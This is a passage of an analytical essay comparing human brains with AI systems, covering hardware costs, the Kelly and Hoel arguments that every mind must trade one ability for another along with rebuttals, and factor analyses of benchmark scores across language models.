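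| Memory | 59–590 terabytes | up to 288 gigabytes per chip | Brain: storing a lifetime of experience in a small space |
| Energy to fetch a stored number | low, because synapses both store and process | hundreds of times the energy of a calculation | Brain: serving one user, or controlling one body |

Fast switching matters most when each step of a task needs the result of the previous one, as in long multiplication. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the average neuron fires only 0.7 times a second, while *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives typical rates of 0.5 to 4. The brain compensates by running 86 billion neurons at once, which suits tasks that divide into many small parts, such as recognising a face.

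Slow nerve signals also limit how big a brain can usefully be. At 120 metres a second, a signal takes about 1.4 milliseconds to travel the length of a human brain. A signal travelling at close to the speed of light can cross a 100-metre data centre in less than a thousandth of that time, although network equipment adds delays. Engineers can therefore build machines far larger than a brain without making them slower to coordinate.

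None of this establishes whether brains or machines have more processing power overall. Estimates for the brain range from 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) attributes the hundredfold spread to disagreement about what counts as an operation. A rough calculation in *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk at the MIT research centre CBMM, puts a lifetime of brain activity at about 10^27 operations, slightly more than the largest AI training run had used at the time.

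Korteling and colleagues add that people misjudge which tasks need a lot of computation. Most people find it much harder to multiply two six-digit numbers than to recognise a friend in a photograph, yet the multiplication takes far fewer elementary steps. This is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Evolution has been improving perception and movement for many millions of years, but abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Machines should therefore overtake people first at tasks people find difficult. The paradox is weaker evidence about what machines will eventually be able to do, because engineers can also work on perception and movement.

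### Why cheap machines need many users

LLMs on ordinary data-centre chips now use less energy per word than a human brain does during speech. Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain's figure at 6 joules per word by dividing its 20 watts by a normal speaking rate of 200 words a minute. This comparison is crude, since a brain does many other things while a person talks. But a second comparison also shows no gap as large as the one Korteling and colleagues described in 2021, when they wrote that brains use energy millions of times more efficiently than computers. The brain performs about 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second for each watt. Most of the 170 AI chips in one survey fall below that range, but some that use low-precision numbers come close to its lower end or exceed it.

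LLMs achieve this efficiency only by serving many people at once. To produce each token, a computer normally has to move all of a model's weights from memory to the processor. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the energy cost of one memory access at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with a few picojoules for a calculation. For a model with 7 billion weights, *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) works out the cost of moving them as

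14 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits per byte × 20 picojoules per bit ≈ 2.24 joules per token.

At Olin-Ammentorp's rate of two tokens per word, that is about 4.5 joules per word, slightly less than a person uses. A model ten times larger would need about 45 joules. But if a hundred people use the larger model at the same moment, the computer can fetch the weights once for all of them, and each person's share falls to 0.45 joules per word. Engineers call this batching. The energy per token for a batch of b users is roughly

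E(b) = m + k/b,

where k is the cost of fetching the weights and m is the cost of each user's own calculations. As the batch grows, k/b shrinks towards zero, but everyone waits longer for the next token.

A brain processes a single stream of experience efficiently, so it never has to wait to batch its inputs with anyone else's. This gives humans an advantage in work like nursing or plumbing, where one body has to react to one changing situation. A robot with its own onboard model can't spread the time and energy of fetching its weights across many users. This problem is getting worse. Ma and Patterson report that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while the rate at which they could move data rose only 17-fold. New designs that put memory closer to the processor could narrow the gap.

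The brain's lead in memory capacity is less impressive than it looks. Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses by 4.7 bits each, but *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* treats that kind of calculation as an upper bound. Matching those totals would take about 200 to 2,000 of the largest chips, and data centres link thousands of chips together. LLMs also have roughly a hundredth or less as many connections as the brain but can recall more facts than any person, so raw capacity is a poor guide to how much a system knows.

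### What fixed weights cost in memory

An LLM's weights normally stay the same while people use it. If a user mentions a new colleague's name, the LLM can use the name while it remains in the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time, but the conversation does not change the weights. A person who hears the name may remember it for years. Brains do not have separate periods for training and use. According to Olin-Ammentorp, people form short-term memories in seconds, integrate knowledge during sleep and build skills over days or months.

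Developers can partly make up for a model's fixed weights by giving it notes to read or a database to search. That works well for names and dates but less well for know-how that is hard to write down. After ten years in an office, an employee can tell which requests are urgent and whose figures need checking, and may never have put any of it into words. A model's notes would have to spell it all out, and long notes use more memory and computation. Fixed weights should therefore hurt machines most in jobs that depend on accumulated experience, and least on tasks that include all the necessary information, such as a mathematics problem.

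Updating an LLM's weights during use is difficult. A brain mostly changes the regions involved in an experience, but Olin-Ammentorp reports that nobody has found an equally selective and efficient way to update a modern LLM. Developers instead train all the weights on huge amounts of data. Training a model with 10 billion weights takes about as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years.

Batching makes it even harder for a model to learn separately from each user. A computer can fetch a model once for a hundred users only if they all use the same weights. If the model learned separately from each of them, the computer would have to fetch a hundred versions, unless the differences were small enough to store separately. Chatbots are therefore forgetful partly because companies share weights among users to keep them cheap. Sharing weights also means that when developers retrain a model, every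 copy gets the changes at once.

### Human text and automatic rewards

Hardware alone cannot explain all of a machine's strengths and weaknesses, because the same chips can run a Go program that cannot write a sentence and a chatbot that can write a novel. A digital computer can in principle run any algorithm if it has enough time and memory, so its hardware mainly affects which abilities take little time and memory. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, by contrast, claims that human-like thought needs human-like tissue. The physicist Dani Bassett, interviewed in *The World's Best Computers May Be Our Brains* (Drake, 2024), thinks people and AI systems differ in both hardware and cognitive strategies.

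Training data can make a machine more like a person. LLMs are best known for their use of language, although Griffiths expected that machines able to copy their knowledge directly might never develop it. They learned it from human writing, whether or not they needed it to communicate with one another. In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in June 2025, Hinton said that LLMs understand language in much the same way as people do.

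Doctors, lawyers, poets and many others wrote the text that models learn from, so a model that imitates it well will have unusually broad abilities. But people write far more about history than about balancing on a bicycle, because they learn to balance by practice, without needing written instructions. A machine that learns mainly from text should therefore be weaker at skills that people share but rarely describe.

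Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, instead favors tasks where a computer can check the result. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a model can write many solutions and a program can check each one. Training then makes the steps in the successful solutions more likely. The same method works for code, because a computer can run it against a set of tests. No human has to mark the answers, so developers can repeat the process millions of times. They cannot do this as easily for a eulogy or a business strategy, where success is harder to define and may take years to observe.

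Go is the clearest example of what rewards can do. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Hinton described how AlphaGo began by imitating expert moves and far surpassed the experts once it generated its own training data. He expects the same in mathematics, since a machine can propose conjectures, test them and learn from its failures. On the day he spoke, an AI system had proved a statement of the mathematician Paul Erdős using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply. Imitation alone is unlikely to produce a method that no human has tried.

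Hinton also believes this kind of learning can spread beyond mathematics. A model could reason from its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another of its beliefs, and use the contradiction to improve without new data. This might well help, but a contradiction only shows that at least one belief is false, not which one. A model could also make all its beliefs consistent and still be wrong about the world. In mathematics a proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid, but in history or medicine somebody usually has to look for more evidence.

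If rewards are an important cause of machines' strengths in mathematics and code, those strengths partly reflect developers' choices. Developers who found an easy way to check legal arguments or lesson plans could produce machines with different strengths on the same hardware. Today's strengths may therefore be a poor guide to those in a few years.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call human-like intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". An intelligence can be familiar in its behavior or in its underlying mechanisms. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same subject. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, warns that people who expect AI to act just like a person before it becomes superintelligent may be caught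 off guard.

These differences affect how to interpret a machine's mistakes. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier gives it a completely wrong label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people cannot see, although critics have taken such errors as proof that the classifier never learned what the objects were. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone without showing that people lack general intelligence. They conclude that a glaring error does not by itself disprove high general ability in a machine.

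Some invented numbers show why. Suppose one in 10,000 very capable people would mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, compared with one in ten people with a severe brain injury. The mistake is 1,000 times more likely from an injured person, so it is strong evidence that something is wrong. Now suppose half of very capable machines make some mistake of this kind, compared with nine in ten poor ones. The mistake is only 1.8 times more likely from a poor machine, so it is weak evidence about the machine's overall ability.

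A high IQ score may predict many other abilities in a person, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a machine's score does not justify the same assumptions. They are right that neither a success nor a failure by itself shows how capable a machine is in general. But repeated failures across many kinds of task would be evidence of low general ability, and even a single kind of error can disqualify a machine from a job where that error would be dangerous.

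Chilson and Schwitzgebel are less convincing when they predict that humans will probably keep some advantages for as long as human and AI architectures differ. A different architecture is a reason to expect a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses, but the hypothetical Machine C has a different pattern and still beats people at every task. To support their prediction, they would also need to argue that machines cannot raise their weakest abilities above the human level.

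### Whether machines that see like people work like people

Image-recognition networks are a good test of whether AI systems resemble brains internally, because neuroscientists have used them as models of the visual brain. A network's artificial neurons, or units, each respond more strongly to some images than to others. Researchers show the same images to a network and an animal, then try to predict each real neuron's response from the units' responses. If the predictions are good, the researchers often call the network "brain-like".

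In *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar tested how well artificial neural networks predict the responses of neurons, and how well neurons predict the responses of the networks' units. They recorded neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area that helps to recognise objects. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) also describes the study, which used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, and another 300 in styles such as outlines and drawings. Muzellec and Kar report that the better networks could account for about 50% of the variation in the neurons' responses, but many of the networks' units responded in ways that could not be predicted from the neurons' responses.

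Muzellec and Kar tested whether the mismatch arose because too few neurons were recorded by using one monkey's neurons to predict another's. The predictions worked equally well in both directions, which makes it more likely that the networks use features that monkey brains do not, although unrecorded neurons might still match some of the leftover units. The units that did match the brain were also better at predicting human behaviour. A network can therefore give many of the same answers as a person while relying partly on different features, which could explain how a system that usually seems familiar can make strange errors.

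Silicon hardware alone doesn't explain the mismatch, because its size depended on what the researchers had trained a network to do and on how well the network resisted misleading changes to images. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) also found that learning matters. It compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same architecture by which aspects of a human brain's responses each could predict. In 23 of 29 pairs, the difference between the two networks was larger than in 90% of similarly accurate pairs of human brains.

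Language models may process information more like humans do than image classifiers do. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compared several kinds of LLM with recordings of the magnetic fields from people's brains, and found that LLMs and brains process language partly through the same sequence of steps. These recordings cannot pick out single neurons, so they could miss the kind of mismatch that Muzellec and Kar found. The similarity is still surprising for systems with such different hardware, and a likely reason for it is that LLMs learn from human text.

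## Whether every mind must give up one strength to gain another

A machine can work differently from a brain and still be better than people at everything, unless every gain in one ability requires a loss in another. In 2017, the technology writer Kevin Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel each argued in an essay that it does. Kelly's essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, is on his website, The Technium. Hoel, who writes the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, has since updated the other essay there. Both were responding to warnings about superintelligence, a machine that would outthink people as easily as people outthink children or ants.

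### Many abilities instead of one

Kelly objects to picturing intelligence as a ladder with small animals at the bottom, people higher up and future machines above them. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody has found a single measure that would rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla. Kelly concludes that every mind is a bundle of separate abilities, and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless.

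The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that the conclusion doesn't follow, even if intelligence has many dimensions. A center fielder in baseball has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit with power. Every center fielder in the major leagues is far better than Felten at all of these, and so dominates him in the sense used earlier. Joe Carlsmith makes the same point about houses in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Many things make a house good to live in, but a mansion can still be preferable to a shack.

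*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) parodies this kind of reasoning by applying it to size. Size also has several dimensions, since one object can be taller than another but weigh less. By Kelly's logic, "larger than a human" would be meaningless, even as a description of a cargo ship.

A reader of Felten's post objected that everyone knows which skills a center fielder needs, but nobody has a similar list for intelligence. This is a problem for measurement because researchers can show that a machine beats people on every task they have tried, but not on tasks they haven't thought of. The objection doesn't help Kelly much, though, because without a complete list nobody can be sure that the list would include something people will always do better.

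Felten expects machines to pass people gradually, in one dimension after another. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) observes that as machines pass people in more domains, it gets harder to argue that human and machine strengths balance out overall. But counting domains can mislead, because the ones where people still lead may be the hardest.

### Generalists and specialists

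Kelly's argument about trade-offs is better. He compares a general-purpose mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs passably but none very well. Engineers can't optimise everything at once, so he expects a "do everything" mind to perform worse than minds built for one purpose. Some machines can outrun people, and others can lift more or cut more precisely, but 200 years after the industrial revolution no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

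Hoel makes a similar case from evolution. An organism that could outdo every living thing in that creature's own environment would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal famous for its toughness), multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel thinks that no such organism could exist, because a mutation that helps in one environment often, and perhaps always, does harm in others, and that intelligence follows the same rule. The essay cites the no free lunch theorem, a result about average performance over all possible problems, but relies on the broader principle rather than the mathematics. Hoel concludes that specialists would outcompete any general intelligence, because they can sacrifice some abilities to maximise others.

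One of Hoel's readers replied that people are still better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and that some designs are simply worse than others. There may be a boundary where every gain requires a loss elsewhere, but people could be a long way from it. The reader compared this to the speed of light, which nothing can exceed, though machines can still be very fast by human standards.

An invented example with two tasks shows what the argument needs. Suppose a design's scores on the two tasks, x and y, can add up to no more than its budget b:

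x + y ≤ b.

The Pareto frontier is then the line x + y = b, where gaining a point on one task means losing a point on the other.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| General machine | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Specialist machine | 10 | 0 | 10 |

All three designs use their whole budget, so all three satisfy Kelly and Hoel's rule. The specialist beats the general machine on task 1, even with a slightly smaller budget, but the general machine still beats the human on both tasks. So a machine can lose to specialists in every field and still outperform people in all of them.

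If the general machine's budget were cut to 6, it could score (4, 2), (2, 4) or (6, 0), or tie with the human at (3, 3), but it could not dominate the human. The trade-off argument therefore supports Kelly's conclusion only if people are already on or near the frontier for the machine's budget. Even with an equal budget, a machine could score (4, 4) and dominate the human if human brains waste some of their budget and a better design could get 8 points from the same resources.

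Kelly's many dimensions matter here because domination gets harder as the number of tasks grows. With a budget of 11, the machine dominates the human whenever it puts between 3 and 8 points into task 1, which is 5/11 of the frontier, or about 45%. With ten tasks, a human score of 3 on each and the same ratio of budgets, the share falls to (5/11)⁹, or about 1 in 1,200. A machine with nearly twice the human budget would therefore almost never surpass people at everything by chance. Its developers would have to improve its weakest abilities or give it a much larger budget. At ten times the human budget, the share rises to (9/10)⁹, or about 39%.

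### How much specialists gain

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) present the newest version of the trade-off argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This rules out a machine that is good at every possible task, but people do only a finite number of things, so a machine could in principle have enough energy to beat them at all of those.

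Goldfeder and colleagues also describe negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a network worse at another. Suppose training on one task would raise a connection's strength by 0.03 and training on another would lower it by 0.03. Training on both together leaves the connection unchanged, which helps neither task. Tasks with a common structure can instead help each other. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system also trained to fold laundry would predict protein structures as well as a specialist such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. They make an exception for systems that contain specialised parts and send each problem to the right one.

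They concede a lot to the other side in their own proposal, which is that researchers should aim for a system that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do. The system would not have to be good at all those tasks at once, but if it adapted quickly enough, people would not stay ahead of it at any task for long.

*Economy of Minds* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that specialising helps. Its AI agents bid at auction for the right to work on a problem. In a test on financial questions, the researchers added a generalist agent with all four available tools, but specialised agents still won many auctions. The generalist's instructions had to cover everything from accounting consistency to the format of each tool, so they became broad and cautious, while a specialist's instructions fitted one narrow problem. This is good evidence of a trade-off when the space for instructions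 is limited, but it isn't evidence that people are near the frontier, because the generalist was losing to other machines.

Even among machines, specialists do not always outperform generalists. Gao and Meluso (2026) compared groups of simulated agents that could interpret either a few kinds of action (specialists) or many (generalists) in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*. Specialists did better under loose limits because they sampled the possible decisions more effectively, while generalists did better under tight limits because they were better at estimating which direction would bring an improvement.

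A generalist can also match every specialist if it is good enough. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves this for text prediction. Excess loss is the amount by which a model's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. It can't be negative, so if a model's average excess loss over a mixture of tasks is zero, it must be zero on each task. A specialist that ignores a distinction needed for another task will do worse on that task. But real models are finite and do have some excess loss, and a small average can still include a large loss on one task.

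Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* argues that doing a narrow task well enough requires general ability. A powerful network trained to read handwriting could use the meaning of a sentence to work out an illegible word, and after training on enough handwritten treatises it might be able to discuss philosophy. Something similar has happened with LLMs, which learned to translate, summarise and write programs largely by practising one narrow task, predicting the next word. But a narrow task teaches general skills only when the data is rich enough. AlphaFold became very good at predicting protein structures but never learned to converse, because protein data contains no conversations.

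### When time and memory run short

Many people who expect machines to surpass humans rely on the fact that a digital computer can in principle run any algorithm. Kelly replies that this holds only with unlimited time and memory, and that in practice the hardware determines what a computer can do quickly. He concludes from this that human-like thought needs human-like tissue.

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had the same disagreement in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said that human intelligence only seems general, and gave chess as an example of something people are terrible at. Hassabis answered that brains and AI models can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also pointed out that people invented chess, science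 and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Hassabis does accept that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, think this settles the question, because people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both sides therefore agree that finite minds specialise, but that doesn't prevent AI from surpassing people. If hardware determines which tasks a mind can do quickly, it limits people too. A person with pencil and paper can follow a computer's method for multiplying two numbers, but will take billions of times longer.

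Kelly's argument is also about imitating human thought, and Felten points out that a superintelligence would only have to outperform us, not be like us. Kelly's argument is stronger for tasks that depend on predicting human reactions, because a close copy of human thought would help with those. But LLMs learn a lot about how people react from what people have written, without copying human neurons.

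### How close people are to the limit

Kelly asks why human intelligence couldn't already be at the maximum, or just below it. In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel, the blogger Kaura points out that Kelly offers no positive evidence that it is. Kaura agrees that no mind can optimise everything, but thinks brains involve many compromises that a machine would not need.

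Some of these compromises are physical. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's birth canal, which can't be much wider in an animal that walks on two legs. A bigger brain would also need more food, produce more heat and have longer delays, because nerve signals are slow. Smaller, more tightly packed neurons might help, but human neurons are already close to the size at which they would start firing at random. Carlsmith adds that brains get tired after a few hours, deteriorate over decades and have to contain their own repair mechanisms. He thinks human abilities are nowhere near any hard limit.

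Other compromises come from what our ancestors needed. Evolution selected people for having children and getting on in a group, and Kaura suggests that being likeable was sometimes an easier way to benefit from intelligence than being intelligent. A machine could give up abilities that mattered only to our ancestors. One of Hoel's readers suggests trading accuracy at throwing stones at mammoths for better predictions of the stock market. A trade like this can make a machine better than people at everything they now care about, but it would still be worse than them at throwing stones.

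Kaura also argues that abilities don't compete with each other, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. But correlations among people reveal little about trade-offs between different designs, because people resemble cars of the same model. Among such cars, the well-maintained ones are faster and also use less fuel, because maintenance helps with both. Sports cars are still faster than other models and use more fuel.

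We have direct evidence that people are far from the frontier on some tasks. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) lists things that programs could do and people could not, such as working out a password from the sound of typing, or telling from a photograph of someone's retina whether they smoke. He also quotes a thought experiment by LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts the roughly one million nerve fibres running from each of a newborn's eyes to the brain and reconnects them in a random order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture.

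Chess is another such task. Goldfeder and colleagues even say that Magnus Carlsen is good at it only by human standards. They think evolution made people into specialists, which suggests that people might be close to the frontier on tasks that mattered for survival, such as seeing, moving and dealing with other people. Moravec, whom Yampolskiy quotes, expected machines to catch up at these tasks too, though later than at others.

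The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a different reason to think that people are near the limit on many tasks. In an interview with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, he said that most real-world tasks are unlike chess because they need common sense and an understanding of vague instructions. He thinks people are limited at such tasks by how much anyone knows about the world, not by biology. For example, a faster brain would not help a doctor choose between two drugs that nobody has compared.

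Narayanan is probably right about many tasks, but a shared limit would not stop machines from dominating people. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss better than half the time, so a machine would only tie with people there. A machine that ties on some tasks and wins on the rest still dominates. Machines may also overcome a lack of knowledge by reading more of what is already known or by running more experiments. Kelly is right that experiments on living cells take months however clever the experimenter is, but a machine could run many at once.

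Persuasion is a useful test because it is an old social skill and depends on knowledge as well as speed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included champion debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than these experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. AI also raised more than three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm.

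The researchers then made an AI system answer at human speed and in messages of human length. After coaching, the experts could tie with it, so they seem to be about as good as this AI when both have the human budget of words and time. With its own budget, the AI wins, apparently because it can supply more information more quickly. The experiments cover only written conversation, where a person can't use a smile or a tone of voice. But they show that people near the frontier for a human budget can still lose to a machine with a larger one.

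### Whether tools and specialist parts count

Hoel's claim is about what one brain or one neural network can do. Many AI systems in 2026 are more than one network. A chatbot can write and run programs, search databases and hand work to other models. If all of that counts as one system, trade-offs matter much less.

Suppose a system contains the specialist that scores (10, 0), another that scores (0, 10), and a router that chooses between them. If the router always chooses correctly, the system scores (10, 10). Storing both specialists takes 20 units of resources, but running one at a time takes only 10. Some LLMs already work this way internally, sending each piece of text to a few specialised groups of connections. Kaura points out that people have little control of this kind. If a good memory interfered with creativity, nobody could switch theirs off to write a poem, but engineers could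 build a machine that did.

Trade-offs return when a system has to do two things at once, or when the router makes mistakes. Suppose each specialist solves 90% of the problems in its field, and the router picks the right one 95% of the time. If the wrong specialist always fails, the system solves 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%, of problems. That is worse than each specialist does in its own field, but still better than a person who solves 80%.

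If a human brain can be one mind despite having separate parts, separate parts shouldn't disqualify a collection of programs. Kelly is poorly placed to object, because he describes human minds as societies of different kinds of thinking, a phrase he takes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

Carlsmith suggests, as a practical rule, that many smaller systems can count as one if together they automate a task almost completely. An accountant's calculator doesn't count as an accountant, because a person decides what to calculate. But a model that decides when to use a calculator counts as one system with it, and the system's costs should include the calculator's.

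This rule suits questions about jobs, but it can hide a lack of understanding. A chatbot that relays a Go engine's moves will play superbly but may be unable to explain any of them, so it could be a poor Go teacher. Human teams have a similar problem, which Kaura thinks is worse because their members have to coordinate in vague language and mostly have the same abilities.

The comparison also has to treat people the same way. Anyone with a laptop can run a Go engine, so people and machines tie at Go if both may use tools. Yampolskiy thinks a machine combining all the AI abilities of 2020 would have beaten any individual person on average across all possible problems, but perhaps not humanity as a whole.

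People who use an AI system as a tool can match it by always copying its answer, but they may do worse if they sometimes overrule it. Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time and a person 80%, and the person overrules the machine in one case out of five without knowing who is right. The pair will be right 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92% of the time, which is worse than the machine alone. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* also mocks the argument that people with such a tool can never fall behind, by arguing that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone. Unlike size, performance may not add up. People can help only if they have information the machine lacks or can tell when it is wrong, and otherwise they become what Yampolskiy calls a bottleneck.

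### Hoel's list in 2026

Hoel listed seven things that no single brain or network could do together. A 2026 chatbot with suitable software and a robot to control can attempt all of them:

| Hoel's task | How the system would do it | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Play perfect Go | Run a Go engine | Far better, though probably not perfect |
| Find two matching pixels on a noisy screen | Run a short program that compares colours | Far better |
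| Factor immensely large numbers quickly | Run a factoring program | Far better, though the numbers that protect encrypted messages are still too large |
| Bluff in poker | Run a poker program | Better than top professionals at Texas hold 'em |
| Come up with a funny story | Write it without help | A matter of taste |
| Move with agility | Send commands to a robot | Worse in most settings |
| Plan world domination | Write a plan | Nobody has tried it out |

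The first four rows depend on separate programs, so Hoel could fairly object that they don't show that one network can do everything. But no person can do everything on the list either. Hoel asked for perfection at Go, and Kelly asked for a mind that beats every specialist, but a machine can beat people without meeting either standard.

The essay's other evidence is out of date. Hoel pointed out in 2017 that a network trained on one task usually did poorly on another, but a single LLM can now write stories and working programs, translate, and answer legal questions. In a note added to the essay, Hoel concedes that individual systems can do well at many tasks without switching between modules. Hoel now expects to live to see AI as general as a human, but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

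Agility is the clearest remaining human advantage on the list. Kelly's observation that no single machine beats an average person at everything remains true for similar reasons. A chatbot can explain how to change a nappy or repair a tap, but no robot does the whole range of household jobs as well as an ordinary adult. Trade-offs may be part of the reason, since a robot has to carry its own motors, sensors and batteries. Another part may be that movement has been evolving for far longer than engineers have been building robots.

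## How much AI systems differ from one another

No AI system can yet do everything an ordinary adult can, but a group of systems might if their weaknesses differ, because each could do tasks the others fail at. If they all fail at the same tasks, adding another system helps little, and people will keep doing those tasks for longer.

### Models as test-takers

Researchers compare AI models using factor analysis, a method psychologists developed for human test scores. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that models take the place of people and tasks take the place of test questions. The analogy is mathematical, so it does not assume that models think like people.

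In the simplest version, a model's score on a test is

score = λ × f + e,

where f is the model's standing on a factor that all the tests share, λ (the loading) is how strongly this test depends on the factor, and e is everything specific to the test, including luck. Suppose all the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, their scores will correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the factor will account for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation on one and 64% on the other. Researchers observe only the correlations and work backwards to the loadings. If one factor cannot reproduce the correlations, they add another. To decide when to stop, they often generate random data of the same size and keep only the factors that are larger than those in the random data.

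Principal component analysis, by contrast, summarises all the variation, including what is specific to one test, so its percentages are higher when there are few tests. If the average correlation between tests is 0.5, the largest component accounts for about 63% of the variation on four tests but only 51% on forty. A high percentage from a few benchmarks is therefore less impressive than it seems, and is hard to compare with the roughly 40% that psychologists find in people.

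### From three factors to one

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors. One, which they called comprehension, accounted for 33% of the variation, the ability to predict the next piece of a text for 31%, and reasoning for 17%. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, which looks like a trade-off. But 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, many of the models were different sizes of the same one, and the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly.

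Larger studies found that one factor accounts for most of the variation in models' scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) covered 591 models, selected from 3,862 in a public repository by removing near-duplicates. Scores on 12 tests of mathematics, knowledge, reading and reasoning were all positively correlated, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. A much weaker factor linked the knowledge and reading tests. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in creative work, with one factor accounting for more than 80% of the variation among 83 models scored in six domains.

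These results conflict less than they seem to. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found were positively correlated, at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could summarise part of what they had in common. The number of factors researchers find also depends partly on which tests they include, and the later studies left out raw text prediction, the skill that had seemed to get worse when models learned to follow instructions.

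Ilić and Gignac suggest that their own figure may be too high for the same reason, since none of their tests covered spatial ability. Their twelve tests were also very long, with a median of 300 questions. A person could not take them all in one sitting, but a model does not get tired. Long tests reduce the effect of chance on each score, which raises the correlations.

### When progress looks like general ability

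A more serious problem is that newer models tend to be better than older ones at almost everything, which can produce a general factor even among unrelated skills.

Suppose that developers release four models a year, and that each model has a score for maths and a score for drawing:

| Release year | Maths and drawing scores of the four models |
|---|---|
| 2024 | (20, 20), (20, 40), (40, 20), (40, 40) |
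| 2025 | (40, 40), (40, 60), (60, 40), (60, 60) |
| 2026 | (60, 60), (60, 80), (80, 60), (80, 80) |

Within any one year, the correlation between maths and drawing is exactly zero, perhaps because separate teams of engineers worked on them independently. Across all twelve models, however, the correlation is 0.73, because the average scores for both rise by 20 points a year. The largest component then accounts for 86% of the variation.

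Psychologists would have the same problem if they tested six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds together. The older children would have larger vocabularies and bigger feet, so a "general factor" would link vocabulary to foot size. Psychologists avoid this in intelligence testing by comparing people of the same age.

The invented correlation of 0.73 is realistic. Ilić and Gignac found the same average correlation between their tests, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across more than a dozen benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warns that these correlations depend heavily on the range of model release dates. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same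 order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so it is more likely to rank models differently from the other benchmarks.

Even with a correlation of 0.73, two benchmarks can rank the same models differently. If scores follow a bell curve, a model that beats another on one benchmark also beats it on a second about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

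Two studies tried to remove the effect of progress. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing, and the main results use only 19 models and five benchmarks. Krakauer calculated how much each benchmark's scores rose with release date, then analysed only how far each model was above or below that trend. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) took a similar approach with model size, using data from 4,395 models on 19 kinds of problem, from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects.

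The next table shows what these corrections do, along with two from the studies above.

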